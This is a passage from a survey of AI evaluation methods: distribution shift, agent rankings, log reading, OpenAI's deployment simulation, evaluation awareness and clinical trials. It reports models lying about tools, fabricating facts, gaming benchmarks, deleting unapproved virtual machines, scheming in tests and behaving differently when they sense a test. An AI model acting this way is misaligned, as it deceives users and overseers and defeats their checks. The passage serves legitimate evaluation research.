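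On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line. For satellite images from later years, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation between models (R² = 0.984). For camera traps at new locations, R² was 0.881 among models that had first learned from a large general collection of photographs. The lines appeared after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

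Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The line's slope is b, and a shifts it up or down. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved the model along the line without changing the line.

Even if the line fits perfectly, it can't be used to predict a model's score at a new site until someone has tested other models there. For example, b could be 1 at two new hospitals, while a is −0.5 at the first and −1 at the second.

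| | Familiar data | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| Model B | 80% | 63% | 44% |

Model A scores higher everywhere, so the original test is enough to choose between the two models. But if each hospital needs at least 75% accuracy, the first should use model A and the second should use neither, and the original test scores don't distinguish the two hospitals. If several older models had already been tested at each hospital, the developer could fit a line for that hospital and use it to predict a new model's score there.

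That prediction assumes the new model follows the old line. On the camera-trap task, models that started from general photographs followed a different line from those trained only on camera-trap images. The old line could therefore be useless when a developer trains a model in a new way and wants to predict its performance.

On one medical task, accuracy on familiar data hardly predicted accuracy at a new hospital. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect breast cancer in tissue images, then tested them on images from a hospital outside the training data. Models with about 95% accuracy on familiar data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Artificially varying the training images reduced it but did not eliminate it.

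Rankings also changed in the newer satellite studies. Shang and colleagues tested three models on finding fields whose crop or land cover had changed between years. SpectralGPT ranked first in Iowa, followed by Prithvi and then SatMAE, and the order was reversed in California. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the reversal may be due to chance. In the wildfire study, both embeddings beat the simpler measures at all four fires when the training data came from the same fire, but lost to them at three of the four when it came from elsewhere, although most of those differences were small.

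### Rankings of AI agents

There is less evidence on agents, models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for looking after industrial equipment. Teams could see their scores on a public leaderboard, and the organisers later tested some agents on hidden tasks. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (the reverse order).

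| Part of the competition | Teams compared | Rank correlation, public and hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | −0.13 |

In planning, the public leaderboard and the hidden test ranked the teams in roughly the same order, but scores were 11.3 points lower on average in the hidden test. The 20 teams had only eight distinct public scores, so the leaderboard could not separate many of them. The execution result is too uncertain to show much, because its 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45.

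Patel and colleagues also cite an analysis by Bandel and colleagues, who compared agents on six quite different benchmarks and found rank correlations between benchmarks of 0.32 to 0.85. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, then at a correlation of 0.32, whichever of two randomly chosen agents does better on one benchmark also does better on the other about 61% of the time. At 0.85 this rises to about 83%, compared with 50% by chance.

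These figures are weaker than the near-perfect lines in *Accuracy on the Line*, but the two are hard to compare. Different agent benchmarks may test different skills, and an agent that is good at fixing software won't necessarily be good at customer service. The image study also included models ranging from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Developers and customers usually choose between a few strong candidates with similar scores, so small changes can reverse the order.

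Patel and colleagues want benchmarks to report how well their rankings carry over. For industrial agents, an evaluator would leave out each of six task types in turn, as the billing-code study did with institutions, and check whether a ranking based on chillers and compressors, for example, also held for hydraulic pumps. This is still a proposal, and they say the existing evidence is too thin to confirm their position.

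### Reading what agents did during a test

Scores and rankings do not show why an agent succeeded, and the reason often determines whether the agent will succeed elsewhere. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should study the full record of each test, including the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and final answer. The researchers read hundreds of these logs and gathered cases that other evaluators had documented.

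Some agents scored well by finding the answers online or by copying a software fix from a later version of the project. That success would not carry over to a customer whose problem nobody has solved yet. This shortcut is like relying on hospital markers in X-rays, but it is easier to catch because evaluators may see in the log that the agent opened the page with the answer. Other agents scored too low because a tool was missing or the grading was faulty. For example, a scoring bug led the evaluator METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. A customer with working tools might get better results than the benchmark suggests.

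Even a fair score can leave out things users care about. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. They also cite agents that charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. A pass-or-fail score counts such an error the same as a harmless failure to finish.

Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They looked at how often agents succeeded on all five attempts at a task. The benchmark understated this figure by nearly 50% for leading agents because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, including mistakes by the simulated customers. The logs also revealed failures that could be disastrous with real customers and that the score did not reflect. Correcting the score would have fixed the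 underestimate but would not have revealed these failures.

Reading logs costs far less than running more tests, according to Kirgis and colleagues, but evaluators often need another language model to search thousands of pages of logs, and that model makes mistakes too. Logs also cover only the tasks in the test. If every simulated customer writes in clear English about one booking, the logs will contain no evidence of how the agent handles a caller who switches languages or has three bookings under different names.

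## Forecasts made before release and checked against real traffic

Developers write many pre-release tests themselves, and they can't be sure how closely the tasks resemble what users will ask. But a company with a popular chatbot has millions of real requests to its older models. OpenAI now replays some of these requests to a new model before release, a method it calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real traffic.

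### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace model Y with model X.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. X writes the next response, running in software meant to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
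4. The researchers fix a list of behaviours and the grading instructions for each. The share of X's responses that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with X, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The method resembles silent mode, in which a hospital runs a model on its patients but nobody acts on the output. Silent mode uses current patients, though, while the simulation uses the previous model's users. The previous model also wrote the earlier answers in each conversation, so the user was not reacting to the new model. Williams and colleagues simulate only one response per conversation because simulating several did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in early trials.

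The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours, with GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven of the behaviours involve unsafe content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others involve dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the result of a web search.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore blind, but not made entirely before release.

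### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing benchmark of challenging prompts, a set of real conversations where earlier models had gone wrong. The benchmark covers nine of the unsafe-content behaviours, so there were 27 rises or falls to predict over three changes of model.

| Size of the real change | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
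|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation did much better than the benchmark on the larger changes, but there were only 13 of them. Three of the benchmark's six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the benchmark could not predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases and the benchmark in seven.

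Before a release, a developer knows which changes the simulation predicts will be large, but not which will turn out to be large, so they can't use the 92% directly. The simulation's record on those predictions is still useful. Based on the rounded published rates, it predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of them.

### Predicting the rate itself

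The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones across 60 pairs of behaviour and model. Williams and colleagues calculated this correlation on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

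The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are always far more common than others, and any forecast that gets this order roughly right will score well. Across GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and real rates, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

The table shows some of the best and worst GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 responses.

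| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have shown. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

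For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real counts:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real responses and K is the number that the grader flagged. A lower score is better. An error of the same factor raises the score more for a common behaviour than for a rare one, so fabricated facts and lying about tools have a large effect on the result.

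By this measure, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates had barely changed, which made the old rates hard to improve on. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less.

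The result of the comparison with challenging prompts depends on the version of the forecasts. The table gives each version's p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage.

| Version of the analysis | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
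| Final version, after correcting two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team found two errors after seeing the outcomes. One was a faulty calculation for the challenging prompts, and the other was a typing mistake that listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both had made the simulation look better than it was. Because the corrections came so late, Williams and colleagues do not treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, although it falls below the usual threshold of 0.05.

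### The 21-fold miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before that release, although nobody had been looking for it. The result is encouraging, but a single example of a common behaviour is weak evidence of how many new problems the audit would miss.

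The forecast of its rate was much less accurate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The forecast implied an 85% drop from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

Such an error can arise because users start asking for different things, or because the simulator does not behave like the real product. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own users' conversations to it. This gave them three rates for the same model:

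- A: GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's users in the simulator (the forecast)
- B: GPT-5.4 answers its own users in the simulator
- C: GPT-5.4 answers its own users in the real product

The total error is C/A, which splits into two factors:

C/A = (C/B) × (B/A)

C/B reflects only a change in environment, since the requests come from the same users, and B/A reflects only a change in requests. The two effects can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

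The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast for any behaviour would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulator must therefore account for a factor of at least eight (21 ÷ 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault, which they have since fixed, was running the model through different software from the live product. Tools pose a more lasting problem, because web pages and files may have changed since the original conversation.

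Studies at new hospitals can rarely make this separation. The result also suggests that some failures blamed on new users may come from a test that doesn't reproduce real use accurately. But the requests had little opportunity to change, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product, a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

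OpenAI has since started measuring the simulator's accuracy before each release by replaying the current model's conversations to that same model. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error for GPT-5.5 was a factor of 1.2 for unsafe content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

The card also compares simulations of the old and new models. If the simulator halves the rate for both, the predicted relative change is still right, but this holds only if the fault affects both models equally. The simulation found no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, but the earlier miss is a reason not to rely on that finding until someone checks it against real traffic.

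So far, few forecasts made before release have been checked against real traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate the new model's rates. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulator so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with the actual rates.

### Misbehaviour rates changed within a single release

Rates of misbehaviour also varied from week to week while the model stayed the same. For the median behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, but for the behaviours that changed most, the change between models was larger. Changes in users' requests may not be the only cause of the weekly variation, since OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during each release.

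A model's misbehaviour rate can therefore change even when the model does not, just as a wildlife model's accuracy can change over time at a fixed camera. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period but now think the most recent ones would give better forecasts. Their check on GPT-5.4 also covered only two weeks of traffic, starting a week after release, so a forecast that was right for those weeks could have become wrong by the summer.

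### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. WildChat is out of date, and people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, so it can show how well the method works with a poor sample of the target population.

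Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were correct about which would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the estimate is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. That is precise enough to tell rare problems from common ones, but not to decide whether a model meets a strict limit.

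The estimates were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. (The same post gives an average error of only 3.6 for all eight misaligned behaviours, including these six, so the 37 is probably due to a few very large misses or a different way of averaging.) The estimates were probably worse because WildChat contains little of the relevant activity. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

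This weakness affects just six behaviours, but they account for about three quarters of all the flags the graders raised in GPT-5.4's real traffic. An outside auditor with only WildChat would therefore get the least reliable estimates for the most common problems.

WildChat did better at ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Ordinary chats may reveal something about dangerous behaviour too, although Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failings, such as agreeing to too much.

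### What the forecasts leave out

OpenAI samples conversations at random, as both sides in the dispute over forest maps prefer, but it samples them from past traffic. The ChatGPT study also excluded much of that traffic: business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who had opted out of sharing their data, and everything that came through the API, which other companies use to build their own products. Traffic from a hospital's tool built on GPT-5.4 through the API would not have been in the data.

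Williams and colleagues publish one average rate per behaviour for all the traffic they sampled, so a school and a law firm would see the same figure even if their own conversations were eligible. How much the rates differ between groups of users, the equivalent of τ in the hospital studies, is unknown.

The check after release also can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes consistently. If the grader misses about half of a model's lies about tools in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are about half the true rates. For misaligned behaviour, the graders also read the model's private reasoning, and Williams and colleagues worry that future models may reason less openly. When they hid the reasoning from the grader in the WildChat test, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not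 statistically significant.

Replaying old conversations can't show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had. It also can't measure very rare events, which OpenAI defines here as those that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Simulating the tools that agents use

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots because one session may involve hundreds of actions on files and networks. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. This second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool results, as well as read-only access to network services.

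The team tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and had it pick the real one, so a perfect simulation would be picked half the time. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds. They also strengthened the judge, but a different one might find flaws it missed. In a similar test for GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated session was picked 42% of the time.

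OpenAI has partly checked one forecast for agents. A simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the new model. In one real case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted work from those. However, the forecast was somewhat easier to make because part of the replayed traffic came from sessions with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warns that results from its own staff do not directly measure safety for outside customers.

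### Models that can recognise a test

A sepsis model gives the same score to the same patient record whether or not anyone is running a study, although hospital staff may act differently when researchers watch them (the Hawthorne effect). Language models can sometimes tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may respond differently as a result. Abdelnabi and Salem compare this to the Hawthorne effect in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* They note that a model that recognizes a test may comply less readily with harmful requests, or more readily if the requests appear to have no real consequences.

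Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning during the task for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for metagaming, any reasoning about how people will grade or monitor the model.

| Source of the transcript | Labelled a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
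|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench (software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

In every traditional test, the model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of its mistakes on real traffic appeared to involve people doing homework or trying out what the model could do.

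A model can recognise a test without thinking about it during the task. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 identified nearly every AIME transcript as a test, but it reasoned about grading in only 1.5% of them. Results also varied a great deal across the tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing the model's own aims. Almost all of the 26.8% comes from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.7%. In most of the others it was below 3%.

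The simulation's figures are close to those for real traffic, a clear advantage over invented tests. If a few users' requests look like tests, they also look that way in the simulation, so the forecast should include any effect on the model's behaviour. But this comparison replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations to GPT-5.2, and a newer model might notice that it didn't write the earlier answers.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

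Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, argue that evaluators should measure the difference in behaviour directly:

evaluation differential = rate in test-like settings − rate in realistic settings

Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer's limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in real use, well over the limit it appeared to meet. Averaging over both kinds of setting would not reveal the problem, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

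In some experiments, a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. In that work, a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to weaken its sense that content was fake or suspicious. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more.

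*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test as mixed. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stated awareness had only a limited effect on how openly downloadable models behaved in benchmarks. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that stated awareness made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, but it examined the effect on behaviour in depth in just one model.

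Part of the disagreement may come from treating all evaluation awareness as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases where Qwen3-32B inferred that a user was testing its ability from cases where it inferred a test of its limits. Its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher in the first kind. An experiment that pooled the two could find little overall effect because their effects partly cancel.

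Most of these experiments also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, and a model can react to a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic instead looked for signs of recognition inside a Claude model, and found them in about 26% of problems from a version of SWE-Bench but in under 1% of real conversations. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor correctly identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

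A model may still behave differently in tests when its reasoning doesn't mention them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, a harmless feature, to their code more often in test-like settings. They then resampled one model's reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in the test-like setting, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65 points. Because the researchers trained this habit in deliberately, the experiment shows that models can adapt to tests without mentioning them, but not that released models do.

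*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, including making tests more like real use and keeping information about tests out of training data. Deployment simulation makes tests of everyday conversations more like real use, but it can't replace tests that need an unusual temptation, such as a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, because ordinary users rarely provide one. Developers still have to invent those situations, and models still recognise them. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in such situations and found so much evaluation awareness that, according to Transformer, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

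## Trials and field studies with real users

In deployment simulation, no user reads the new model's answers or acts on them. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference too large to be luck must come from having the model. The trial also tests the user and the workflow, including what people tell the model, whether they believe its answers, and whether its advice comes in time. Many of the sepsis alerts in Houston, for example, came too late.

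### Members of the public asking chatbots for medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

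Participants played the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each had a chatbot, running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If 33% of chatbot users named one, for example, about 46% of the control group did.

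The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Model alone | During the conversation | In the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, 29 percentage points were lost because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least another 31 because one came up but users left it out of their answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

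Users also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The comparison with the model alone is a little unfair, because real patients don't arrive with a complete description written by doctors. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem, but both comparisons used volunteers acting out a scenario. People with real symptoms might describe them differently or take the advice more seriously.

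Medical training does not necessarily enable people to make good use of AI help. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

### Benchmarks and simulated patients as substitutes

Bean and colleagues tried two ways of predicting these failures without recruiting users. They first gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

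The researchers then had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human figure. Their results also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. If a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated patients were also 10 points easier for people, a line fitted to the results would have a slope of 1. For naming conditions, the slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. For choosing an action, they were between 0.20 and 0.33. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but every margin of error excludes 1.

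Simulated patients were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs chose the right action or none did. Developers also test agents with simulated users, such as the airline customers in τ-Bench. The medical result is a good reason to compare those simulated customers with real ones, though it does not prove that they are unrealistic.

### Newer models and real users

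The three chatbots are far behind the best models of late 2026, but a member of the research team, writing for Gavi in *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, says that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. That evidence is less direct than the trial's. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that a product OpenAI launched in January 2026 recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, but the test used written cases and involved no patients. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested several newer models on similar cases and found that the failure rate depended partly on the format of the question.

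*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) objects to tests of this kind because somebody has already turned the patient's complaint into a well-formed case, which doctors do by asking questions. The paper cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients after reading the referral letter and taking a history. A newer model that asks better questions might elicit much of what the older chatbots' users left out. None of these studies tested newer models with members of the public on the same task, so we don't know how much better questions would help.

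Clarifying questions can also make users less careful, a side effect that only a test with users would reveal. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose assistant asked such questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking its answers and were more likely to accept wrong ones unchanged.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) recruited real patients with upcoming medical appointments through the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. It compared two structured assistants with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Every group had a language model, so the trial can help a developer choose a design but cannot show whether patients are better off with a model than without one.

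### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

GPT-4o did better in a different role, checking clinicians' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review their notes as they work and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they make the final decision.

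Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. Doctors who did not know which officers had it then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among officers with the tool.

| Type of error | First month | Main period (the next seven weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
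| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. In the main period, about 50% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57% of visits without it. In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance.

At the start, 35% to 40% of visits by officers with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert. The figure was about the same for officers who couldn't see the alerts because the tool ran silently, which meant that many officers with the tool were missing or ignoring them. Penda's staff watched officers at work and found that the tool was often too slow to be useful. The delay had not shown up in testing before the rollout because it grew as more officers used the tool at once.

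Penda cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds. It also coached officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The study cannot separate the effect of the faster software from that of the coaching, and a clinic that only buys the software may get results closer to those of the first month.

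Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the tool prompts officers to record more and the doctors judged visits from the written record. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between pairs of doctors was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

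Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the doctors' ratings. A developer relying on automated graders would therefore have reported a much larger benefit.

### Patient outcomes at the same clinics

The first study found no clear sign that fewer errors led to healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

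*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

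Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Patients were unevenly spread across clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial neither demonstrated a benefit nor ruled out a modest one. The estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more.

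The tool did improve the records again. An expert panel was more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, this one added no incentives to use the tool, so weaker uptake may have reduced its effect.

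AI Consult may still have helped some individual patients. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. A trial of this size could easily miss a benefit limited to rare, serious conditions.

Results from the 16 clinics also support a rough forecast for another similar clinic. The pooled odds ratio was 0.76, where 1 means no effect, and the standard deviation between clinics (τ) was 0.22 on a logarithmic scale. The prediction formula used earlier for the sepsis model gives a range of about 0.4 to 1.4 for a seventeenth clinic, so the effect there could be anything from a large benefit to some harm. This range doesn't account for uncertainty in τ, whose own interval runs from 0.01 to 0.67.

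### Intermediate measures in schools and software

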